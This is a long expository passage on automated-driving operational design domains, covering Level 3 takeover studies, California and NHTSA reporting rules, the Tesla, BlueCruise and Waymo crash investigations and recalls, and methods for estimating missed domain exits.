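Only a few thousand people can have experienced demands to take back control in their own cars, because manufacturers have sold few Level 3 systems and given them narrow domains. Honda was first, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed in Germany. DonanımHaber's *Mercedes'in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Turkish press report, gives the operating conditions of the German systems, and Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives those of the American one.

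| System | Start | Conditions | Status for new cars in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot, Japan | 2021 | Congested motorways, up to 50 km/h | Legend out of production |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | 2021 | Motorways, up to 95 km/h | Suspended |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, United States | 2023 | Certain highways in California and Nevada, clear daylight, up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Paused |
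| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | 2024 | Motorways, up to 60 km/h | Dropped from the revised 7 Series |

The 95 km/h limit must have come after 2021, since Regulation 157 allowed no more than 60 km/h until 2023. Chinese authorities approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Changan's model was approved for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand for certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Both began as trials on named roads.

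These low speeds make the handover easier. At 60 km/h, the full ten-second warning and a normal stop fit within the range of a good radar or lidar, but at 95 km/h they take about 350 m. Limiting the systems to low speeds also made them less useful, because drivers rarely want to travel at 60 km/h on a free-flowing motorway.

The manufacturers reportedly withdrew for commercial reasons. American customers had to buy the hardware for Drive Pilot and then pay $2,500 a year. Mercedes also ended its contract with Luminar, which made the system's lidar. BMW charged €6,000 for its system and dropped it when revising the 7 Series in spring 2026. According to Interia's Polish report *To mogło zmienić sposób korzystania z samochodów. BMW i Mercedes blokują projekt*, BMW also found the system expensive to develop and to bring into line with regulations.

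Padeanu reported in November 2026 that BMW cited weak demand for Level 3 driving but was continuing to develop it (*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Mercedes expects a new generation within a few years. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale, according to the Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026).

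All three companies have shifted their effort to Level 2. BMW's replacement is expected to cost €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to keep watching the road. Customers get a much larger domain for less money, and drivers again have to notice its boundary themselves.

### Rare exits after months of routine use

Simulators are good for comparing designs because researchers can stage the same near-collision for a hundred people without endangering anyone. They can learn, for example, that a sound works better than a light or that holding a phone slows drivers' responses. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of such effects probably carries over to real roads, but the exact response times may not. Only five of the 129 studies they reviewed used a real car. Results are also hard to compare because research groups tend to design their own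 scenarios, so *PADA-AD Test* proposes a standard procedure.

A volunteer in a laboratory is in a very different position from a driver who has used a Level 3 car every day for six months, because the volunteer often knows that a demand to take back control is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant received nine transition demands, each within 30 to 60 seconds of switching to automated driving. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants received demands 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation ended. The experimenter told them to start their secondary task about a minute before each demand, and a countdown showed the time remaining. Practice alone also makes people in such tests about a second faster.

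*Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator findings that drivers respond later, drive less well manually and make more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automated driving. These effects appear to be stronger after longer periods of automation. Those periods last minutes or hours, so the findings can't show what happens to a driver's habits over months.

Daily use of a traffic-jam system would give drivers plenty of practice, but mostly with harmless exits. A system limited to 60 km/h has to hand back control whenever the jam clears. After a hundred such handovers, a driver might respond quickly and calmly to any demand, or she might assume that a demand in sudden fog also means that traffic has sped up, and accelerate. A simulator experiment lasting an hour or two can't show which would happen.

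Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of only 1.14 s. Most of these drivers were probably testers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone answering e-mails would respond. Simulator times can also be inaccurate, because volunteers who feel safe may respond more slowly than they would on a road, while those who expect a takeover request may respond faster.

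The number of participants also limits what these studies can show. To support a claim that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to respond, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers, each facing for the first time an unexpected demand to take over, and see no failures. The studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had more participants than that in total, but under many different conditions.

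Logs from customers' cars could provide this evidence. A manufacturer could record how many transition demands its cars issue, why they issue them, how long each driver takes to respond, where the driver was looking and how many demands end in an automatic stop. It would have to report planned and unplanned exits separately, because many easy handovers at the end of traffic jams would hide a few bad ones in fog. The German systems have been withdrawn from new cars, so these records will accumulate more slowly.

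## What road records say about domain exits

Most manufacturers keep their logs of transition demands private, but authorities collect some routine records from public roads. The longest series comes from California, where since 2014 companies have had to report how often their test vehicles stopped driving themselves.

### What companies filed in California

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company filed a yearly list of its disengagements, with the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a plain-language description of the cause, including any weather, road surface, traffic or construction that contributed. The company also reported how many miles each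 vehicle had driven itself each month.

The reporting rule did not list causes and had no field for leaving the domain. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found only 238 different descriptions in the 8,216 reports for 2022. Test drivers wrote the descriptions from prompts their companies supplied, and some prompts changed between years. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports, so the overall percentages depend heavily on its wording.

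### How studies coded the causes

Researchers have had to create their own categories. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used a pretrained language model to extract causes from the reports for 2014 to 2020. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program to group similar descriptions from 2023 and then labelled the groups by hand.

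Khan and colleagues read all the distinct descriptions and sorted them into 38 causes in seven categories. They also tested whether a large language model could assign the seven categories, using the 2022 descriptions as examples. The model was right for 95% of the 2023 reports but for only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions, because a few stock phrases account for most of the reports.

The table combines their results for 2022 with two earlier studies that they summarise.

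| Year of reports | Reports analysed | Put down to weather or roadworks | Put down to the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 12%, counted together with poor lane markings, debris, emergency vehicles and other road users | Left out of the analysis |
| 2021 | Over 2,500 | No separate figure | 1% of the system's shortcomings |
| 2022 | 8,151 | Construction 0.3%, no category for weather | 0.1% (nine reports) |

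In 2023, construction, obstacles, unexpected road conditions and the behaviour of other road users accounted for 60 of 6,466 reports. Khan and colleagues have no weather category because the descriptions did not clearly mention weather, although the rule required companies to include it.

The study of 2014 to 2018 started with 159,840 disengagements over 3.7 million miles. Its researchers removed about 147,000 reports from two companies whose entries hardly varied, and every case in which the vehicle was outside its domain. Excluding the out-of-domain cases is reasonable for a study of how well the systems drive, but it leaves out the cases relevant to domain exits.

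The 1% for 2021 is the closest figure to a count of monitor errors. It covers cases in which the system misjudged the weather, the type of road or the traffic, and so could have missed a domain exit or detected a false one. In another 8% of the 2021 reports, the system switched itself off correctly and no hazard followed. Some of these may have been recognised domain exits, but the study does not separate them.

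The low figure of nine reports in 8,151 probably doesn't measure how often test vehicles left their domains. Companies plan their tests inside the domain, and a test driver who sees a storm coming can take over before the car reaches its limit. In 2022, drivers started 89% of the disengagements, many of them as a precaution. The description in a report also tends to name what the driver saw. If rain shortens the lidar's range and the car fails to brake for a parked van, the likely entry is "inaccurate object detection".

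Companies also differed in what they counted. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and disregarded cases with no bad outcome. This removes evidence of missed domain exits. If a driver takes over in fog that the domain excludes, the car has missed the exit even if it would have come through safely in simulation.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched companies' annual disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with crash records and found that some disengagements in the crash records were missing from the reports.

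The counts are also hard to turn into rates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data omit the types of road the vehicles drove on, and that a company may change the threshold at which its system switches itself off. Companies filed total miles, so nobody can calculate disengagements per mile driven in rain. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. It adds that the reports aren't meant for comparing companies and that they exclude vehicles operating under deployment permits, the ones that carry paying customers.

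### What changed in 2026

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the industry had asked for a measure that left out routine switch-offs. The new monthly reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which will be late August 2026 at the earliest.

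The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. The report must include the date, the time, the coordinates to four decimal places (about 10 m) and a cause. The listed causes include weather, road surface or traffic conditions, and construction. Companies can no longer leave out a takeover on the grounds that a simulation predicted a harmless outcome.

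The time and coordinates are an improvement because anyone with the data can look up the rainfall at that place and minute. But the new reports cover fewer domain exits. The rules list system failure and domain exit as separate reasons for fallback, and only system failures go into the monthly report. If a driver takes over in fog, the company has to report it when the fog has degraded the car's perception, but not when the fog is outside the domain and nothing has malfunctioned.

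Driverless test vehicles have a separate report for immobilisations, which covers where and when the vehicle stopped, how long it stood there and how it was moved, but has no field for the cause. A car that stopped because snow had put it outside its domain therefore looks the same in the data as a car whose computer had crashed. The new reports of hard braking will not help much either, because they cover only decelerations above 5 m/s², while a normal minimal risk manoeuvre in Europe stays at or below 4 m/s².

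The DMV can ask a company about operation outside its domain and request a list of all similar incidents, but only if it has a reason to ask. It may also suspend a driverless testing permit if the vehicles are operating outside the approved domain. Companies therefore have little incentive to search their own logs for missed exits, because they could find evidence against themselves.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a Level 3 deployment permit to submit its test miles, crashes, hard braking and system failures. The list omits the number of transition demands, although every recognised domain exit by a Level 3 car should produce one.

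### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force across the United States since 16 June 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. The amendment extended a one-day deadline to five days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and ended reporting of automated-vehicle crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association (2025). Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) welcomed the programme's survival but criticised the agency for doing little about companies that under-report.

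The crash form that NHTSA introduced with the original order in 2021 has fields for weather, lighting, road type and road surface. It also has a field for whether the vehicle was within its domain, which is unusual for a routine record. However, a company may claim that answer as confidential, which hides it from the public. The company also has to work out the answer, perhaps from the same sensor readings that misled the car. The form records weather as a category such as rain or fog, so it does not distinguish 1 mm/h of rain from 9 mm/h.

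NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not collect mileage, so its crash counts alone cannot give a crash rate per mile. NHTSA also warns that several reports of one crash can appear as separate crashes if there is too little information to match them, and its charts omit reports in which the type of system engaged is unknown.

California now requires companies to send it the full federal reports and will keep that requirement even if the federal government withdraws the order. After a crash, the state may also ask for sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds. The data would show whether the car was in fog when it crashed. If the car had entered the fog two minutes earlier, the recording would begin 90 seconds after the exit that the system missed.

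### Interrupted domains on real routes

European field trials examine how continuously an automated system can drive along an ordinary route. L3Pilot, an EU-funded project, tested Level 3 functions on public roads in several countries. Its successor, Hi-Drive, aimed to close the gaps that real roads create in these systems' operational design domains.

The share of a route inside the domain does not fully describe such interruptions. Suppose the invented motorway car makes a 100 km trip that includes 4 km of roadworks, a 2 km tunnel and 6 km of worn markings, all separate. The car can drive 88 km itself, but in four stretches that average 22 km, so at 110 km/h the driver gets a transition demand about every 12 minutes of automated driving. A single 12 km stretch of roadworks would leave the same 88 km but cause only one interruption, so the driver might be able to read a long report on that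 trip but not on the first.

Counts like these depend on the route, the season and the domain description, so they cannot be carried over to another car. They also include only interruptions that somebody recognised. Trials do have an advantage over customers' cars, because the vehicles can carry extra sensors and cameras, and staff can review the recordings afterwards.

### The UN reports still to come

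Once UN Regulation 185 is in force, manufacturers' reports of operation outside the domain could become the first routine records specifically of domain exits.

The value of domain exit records will depend on details that a count leaves out. An authority would want to know how each case was discovered, for instance through the domain monitor, a passenger's complaint, a remote assistant or a later search of the logs. Ten cases that the monitor found after a short delay would be reassuring, but ten that emerged only from complaints would suggest there are many more. The authority would also need the distance driven in similar conditions, because otherwise a manufacturer with a large fleet in a rainy country would look worse than one with a few cars in a dry country.

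### The missing denominator

The quantity a safety case needs is the share of exits that the monitor fails to recognise:

missed-exit rate = missed exits ÷ (recognised exits + missed exits)

A manufacturer can count recognised exits from its own logs, because each one triggers a transition demand, a restriction or a stop. An unnoticed exit triggers none of these and normally enters a public record only if it causes harm.

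Suppose a fleet logs 400 recognised exits in a year, and investigators find that two crashes followed missed ones. If every missed exit ends in a crash, the fleet missed 2 of 402 exits, or 0.5%. If one in 20 does, it missed about 40 of 440, or 9%. If one in 100 does, it missed about 200 of 600, or 33%. The crash reports would be the same in each case, so they can't establish the miss rate on their own.

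California's old reports partly avoided this problem because a trained person in the car watched the road independently of the monitor. If that person took over in excluded weather, the monitor may have missed a domain exit. But most descriptions lacked the detail needed to identify such cases, and a driver cannot tell 2.4 mm/h of rain from 2.6 mm/h.

### A record that would supply the rate

To measure the rate, someone has to determine after the drive whether the car was inside its domain, using information that did not come from its monitor. That requires four things for the whole drive, including the parts where nothing happened:

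- the car's position and the time
- the domain description in force, in a form that software can read
- the monitor's output
- an independent record of the conditions, for example from road weather stations, roadworks registers or a reference instrument on the car

A program can then apply the description to the independent record, list the exits and check which the monitor recognised. If it finds 200 exits and the monitor recognised 170, the estimated missed-exit rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. A manufacturer could do this for a random sample of drives, add extra drives from days with bad weather, and weight the results by how common each kind of day is.

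The independent record has errors too, and because exits are rare, those errors can account for most of the apparent misses. Suppose a million minutes of driving include 2,000 outside the domain, and the monitor misses 200 of those. If the weather data correctly identify all 2,000 but also wrongly place 1% of the other minutes outside the domain, they add almost 10,000 apparent misses. Only about 2% of the apparent misses would be real.

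A manufacturer could reduce these errors by using only stretches close to a weather station, or by fitting reference instruments to a few cars. Staff could also check saved camera images for each apparent miss. Images can show whether there was snow or a row of cones on the road, but not whether rain had just passed 2.5 mm/h, so the estimate would be more reliable for gross breaches, which are also likely to be more dangerous, than for marginal ones.

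An outside body could do the matching without access to the car's raw sensor data. This would ease the French ministry's worry about trade secrets, although the body would still see the detailed domain description and the monitor's output. The comparison would find exits that the monitor missed, but not gaps in the domain description.

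## Driver assistance used outside its domain

When an undetected domain exit ends in a serious crash, investigators can use the car's stored data to reconstruct the last minutes of the drive. The best-documented cases involve Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. Manufacturers usually state the domain of these systems in the owner's manual, but the software may let the driver switch them on outside it.

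Two American agencies have examined such crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, which manufacturers are not required to follow. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Much of their work on Level 2 has concerned Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, a lane-keeping function.

### Two trucks across the road

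On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) with Autopilot on. The car went under the trailer, killing its driver. Neither he nor the car had braked, although the truck could have been in view for up to ten seconds. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

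Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer for "highways and limited-access roads", and in another passage for roads that drivers enter and leave by ramps. The road at Williston, US Highway 27A, has a central reservation but ordinary junctions. The NTSB calls instructions like those in the manual soft constraints, and limits that the software enforces hard constraints. For example, Autopilot would not switch on unless the driver wore a seat belt.

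The software also identified the type of road from satellite positioning, map data and speed signs read by the camera. On a road without a central divider, it limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed up to 90 mph there. Tesla therefore had most of the information it needed to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, but used it to set a maximum speed. The classification also took into account whether a road had a central divider, but the danger at Williston came from crossing traffic, which Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably detect.

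The NTSB concluded that drivers would keep misusing such systems unless the systems limited their own use to the conditions they were designed for. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that do this, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify them. Christopher Hart, a board member, added that US-27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had read the warning could have thought he was complying with it. He also doubted that many owners read the manual.

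In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before an alert, and made that time depend partly on the type of road. Drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing US Highway 441 at Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The road had 34 junctions and driveways within five miles. The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and for the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel. At 69 mph, the car would have given its first hands-off alert only after about 25 seconds.

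The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to give way combined with the car driver's inattention. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* calls the Delray Beach road "clearly outside" Autopilot's domain. The contributing factors it lists include Tesla's failure to limit the system's use and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits.

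### A motorway with faded lines

On 23 March 2018, between those two crashes, a Tesla Model X left its lane where an exit ramp splits from US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved triangle between the two roads and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) traces the lane departure to Autosteer, which began steering left 5.9 seconds before the impact. Two seconds after the steering began, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead and started to accelerate. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone.

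A rule confining Autopilot to motorways would not have prevented this crash. Tesla's on-screen instructions also excluded roads with faded or ambiguous lane markings, and the NTSB found faded markings near the place where the car left its lane. If they were faded enough to count, the car failed to detect a domain exit; otherwise, the crash exposed a description gap. Tesla did not specify how faded markings had to be, so its instructions can't be used to determine which was the case. As the car steered left, the software briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines, but it did not alert the driver.

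| Crash | Conditions Tesla stated | What the software allowed | Conditions at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Highways and roads with ramps | Any road with adequate lane markings | Divided highway with junctions |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Central divider, clear markings, no cross traffic | The same | Motorway with faded markings |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Limited access, clear markings, no cross traffic | The same | Divided highway with 34 junctions and driveways in five miles |

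### Who has to keep the car inside its domain

Tesla never officially answered the NTSB's recommendation to restrict Autopilot. The NTSB judged the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla argued that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems under SAE's J3016, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that an attentive driver could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads. Tesla said after the Mountain View crash that it could only have happened if the driver was not watching the road, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*.

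Tesla is right that, at Level 2, SAE leaves it to the driver to decide when to use the system. But J3016 defines a domain for any driving automation system, including Level 2, and Tesla had published one. J3016 assigns responsibility during the drive and does not require a manufacturer to leave out a check that the car could easily perform.

The better argument for Tesla's position is that a restriction also takes the system away from attentive drivers, who may benefit from it on an ordinary main road. The crash reports can't show whether they do. However, the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that usually works. A limit that depends on the driver's judgement fails when the driver stops paying attention.

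The case for enforcement is strongest for road type, because the system can check it against a map before switching on. It is weaker for faded lines or fog, which the car would have to detect with its sensors. False exits are also less harmful at Level 2 than in a driverless truck, because the driver should already be watching and can keep driving. They become dangerous if the system disengages suddenly while the driver is looking at a phone.

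NHTSA initially told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop the verification method and would use its ordinary powers if it found a defect. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk, a request that NHTSA (2020) reproduces in its reply.

### The Autopilot inquiry and the recall

NHTSA opened a defect inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of an investigation, partly to examine whether Autopilot made drivers' supervision less effective. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

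By then, Tesla had recalled the cars. In a filing of 12 December 2023, described in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it accepted that the controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. The remedy was a software update. According to a passage quoted by Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, the update added checks on drivers' attention when they used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or while approaching traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer.

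The update therefore left Autosteer available on roads outside its stated domain and supervised the driver more closely there. This could help if the checks work, but the NTSB had recommended a different safeguard. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%.

On the day it closed the inquiry, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" as one of the problems to evaluate. In a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In five of them, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, so the car still controlled its speed but no longer steered.

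The agency's test centre also compared cars with and without the update while the camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. These results were preliminary, and without a mileage figure, 20 crashes aren't enough to tell whether the update reduced the crash rate. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the new attention checks, so NHTSA had to evaluate a remedy that had changed since the recall.

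### Cameras that did not detect their own failure

The other Tesla inquiry concerns conditions that can't be looked up on a map. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. It perceives the road ahead with cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and then introduced software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly.

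NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect when the system's view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne material, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

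These cases support the French ministry's warning about monitors that rely on degraded sensors. A car with a second type of sensor could at least compare the two and detect that one had stopped registering a vehicle. A camera-only car has to infer that failure from its images, and a washed-out image of an empty road can look much like one in which glare hides a stationary car.

An alert just before impact is of little use even to a driver who is watching the road. Level 2 drivers get no equivalent of the ten seconds to take over that Regulation 157 provides, because they are supposed to be watching already. But a driver who has come to rely on the system may be no better prepared than one at Level 3.

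Tesla started to develop an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

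On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the earlier phase (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA has not declared a defect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, it asks Tesla for more about the system's capabilities, design strategy and testing. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. The whole Autopilot inquiry took 32 months.

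### Limiting the system to mapped roads

General Motors introduced Super Cruise in 2017 as a hands-free system that works only on roads the company has mapped. Ford's BlueCruise also restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways. Both use a camera to monitor the driver. A system restricted to mapped roads without junctions would have stayed off at Williston and Delray Beach, regardless of what the driver had read in the manual.

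Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that this leaves much unsolved. On 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a car stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the stopped car's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the Mach-E drivers nor the system braked or steered just before impact. Prosecutors charged the Mach-E driver in Philadelphia with homicide while driving under the influence.

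Both cars were on interstate highways, the kind of road for which Ford designed the system. A stationary car in a live lane can appear on any such road, so the system or its driver must handle it inside the domain. The work zone is different because a manufacturer could exclude work zones from the domain. An ordinary road map is not enough to detect them, so the system would need current map data or cameras that recognise the cones.

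On 31 March 2026, the NTSB adopted its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that the drivers had relied too much on the automation. According to Particle News, investigators also found that the driver-facing camera missed long periods of inattention, that drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and that the system allowed speeds up to 20 mph above the limit. Newsday reports that Ford says BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention.

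The NTSB asked Ford to reduce speeding and improve driver monitoring. It also called for federal performance standards for Level 2 safety features and for crash data recording. NHTSA has opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto. The NTSB's recommendations treat limits on speed and attention as part of the same problem as limits on road type. This seems right, because a car that stays on approved roads but exceeds the speed limit by 20 mph is still operating in conditions its designers could have excluded.

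### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, which took effect in September 2024. The manufacturer must declare the conditions within which the system is designed to assist, called its boundaries, and describe them to the approval authority. The system must aim to detect when it reaches a boundary, inform the driver, and end its assistance in a way the driver can control.

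At least as much of the regulation concerns the driver. The system must warn a driver who looks away from the road for about five seconds and make the warning more insistent if it has no effect. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. Manufacturers may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. Hart had raised a similar concern that the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary drivers to conclude that they need not pay attention.

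Under these rules, a manufacturer that declared "no cross traffic" as a boundary would have to try to detect roads with junctions and could not rely on the manual alone. It could avoid this by declaring a wider domain, but would then have to satisfy the authority that the system assists safely on such roads. The duty is still loose, because the manufacturer need only "aim to" detect a boundary and the text, like Regulation 157, sets no maximum share of missed exits. An authority might therefore find it hard to reject a system that detects fog poorly.

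### What crash investigations leave out

An investigation can establish in detail how one car behaved, including when Autosteer began to turn, to the tenth of a second. One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that the software prevents use outside the domain or that a driver will always intervene. The NTSB's recommendation to restrict Level 2 systems is based on this kind of evidence and does not depend on a crash rate.

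Estimating how much a restriction would help requires crash rates per mile inside and outside the domain. Suppose investigators examine ten serious crashes with a Level 2 system on and find that eight happened on roads outside its domain. If those roads account for 40% of the miles driven with the system on, the crash rate there is six times as high as on roads inside the domain. If they account for 80%, the two rates are the same. Investigators could not tell from the ten case files which was true. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems on, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order still does not require this.

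Crash investigations also leave out successful corrections. Days before the Mountain View crash, Autopilot had steered the same car towards the same spot, and the driver corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened several times. This became public only because he later died there. Other drivers must have braked for trucks on roads like US-27A, and some may have avoided a crash because the system braked when they didn't, but investigators don't hear about these cases.

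The missing cases are also unevenly spread between manufacturers. At Williston, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the car's data. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are therefore a minimum. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data after a crash may report more cases than one that learns of crashes from police or customers, even if its system is safer.

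## Driverless fleets at the edge of their domain

A Level 4 taxi has no driver to make up for a weak domain monitor, so the car and the company's remote staff have to detect the edge of the domain. These fleets are also better documented than privately owned cars, because the operator owns every vehicle and can search all the logs. US law also requires the operator to file a recall report when it finds a safety defect, even if the repair is a software update or a new rule about where the cars may go.

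Most of the documented cases concern Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Its reports often help distinguish a missed exit from a description gap, or from an exit that the car noticed but handled badly. The main obstacle to making these distinctions is that the reports omit the domain in force at the time. California's DMV publishes a description of each company's domain, but when the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, asked about requiring companies to disclose later changes publicly, Waymo (2026) opposed the requirement.

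### The car in the creek

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, and retrieving the car took most of a day, as Government Technology reported. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another Waymo car in the city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026).

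Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the car was swept away. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo says that a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" on a higher-speed road when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The company left the field for the cause blank and omitted the distance at which the car detected the water, which would help to show whether the car could have stopped in time. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 40 mph takes about 40 m to stop.

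The most natural reading is that the car detected the exit but responded badly, because it detected the water and slowed when it should have stopped. This assumes that the written domain excluded water too deep to cross. If it did not, the case was a description gap. The car may also have detected the water but missed the exit because it misjudged the depth, which cameras and lidar usually cannot measure. It is unclear from the report which of these happened.

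The interim remedy fits a description gap slightly better. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude further conditions with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads. It did this by applying weather-related operational controls and map changes to every affected vehicle that day. The word "further" implies that some limits already existed, but Waymo does not list them. The interim remedy makes cars less likely to encounter a flood but does not change how they respond to one.

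Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to describe it in an amended version. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on additional software safeguards in late May. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) later referred to a software update that addressed the problem. That update does not match the interim remedy in the recall report, so the article describes either a later step or, loosely, the weather controls.

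### Storms after the recall

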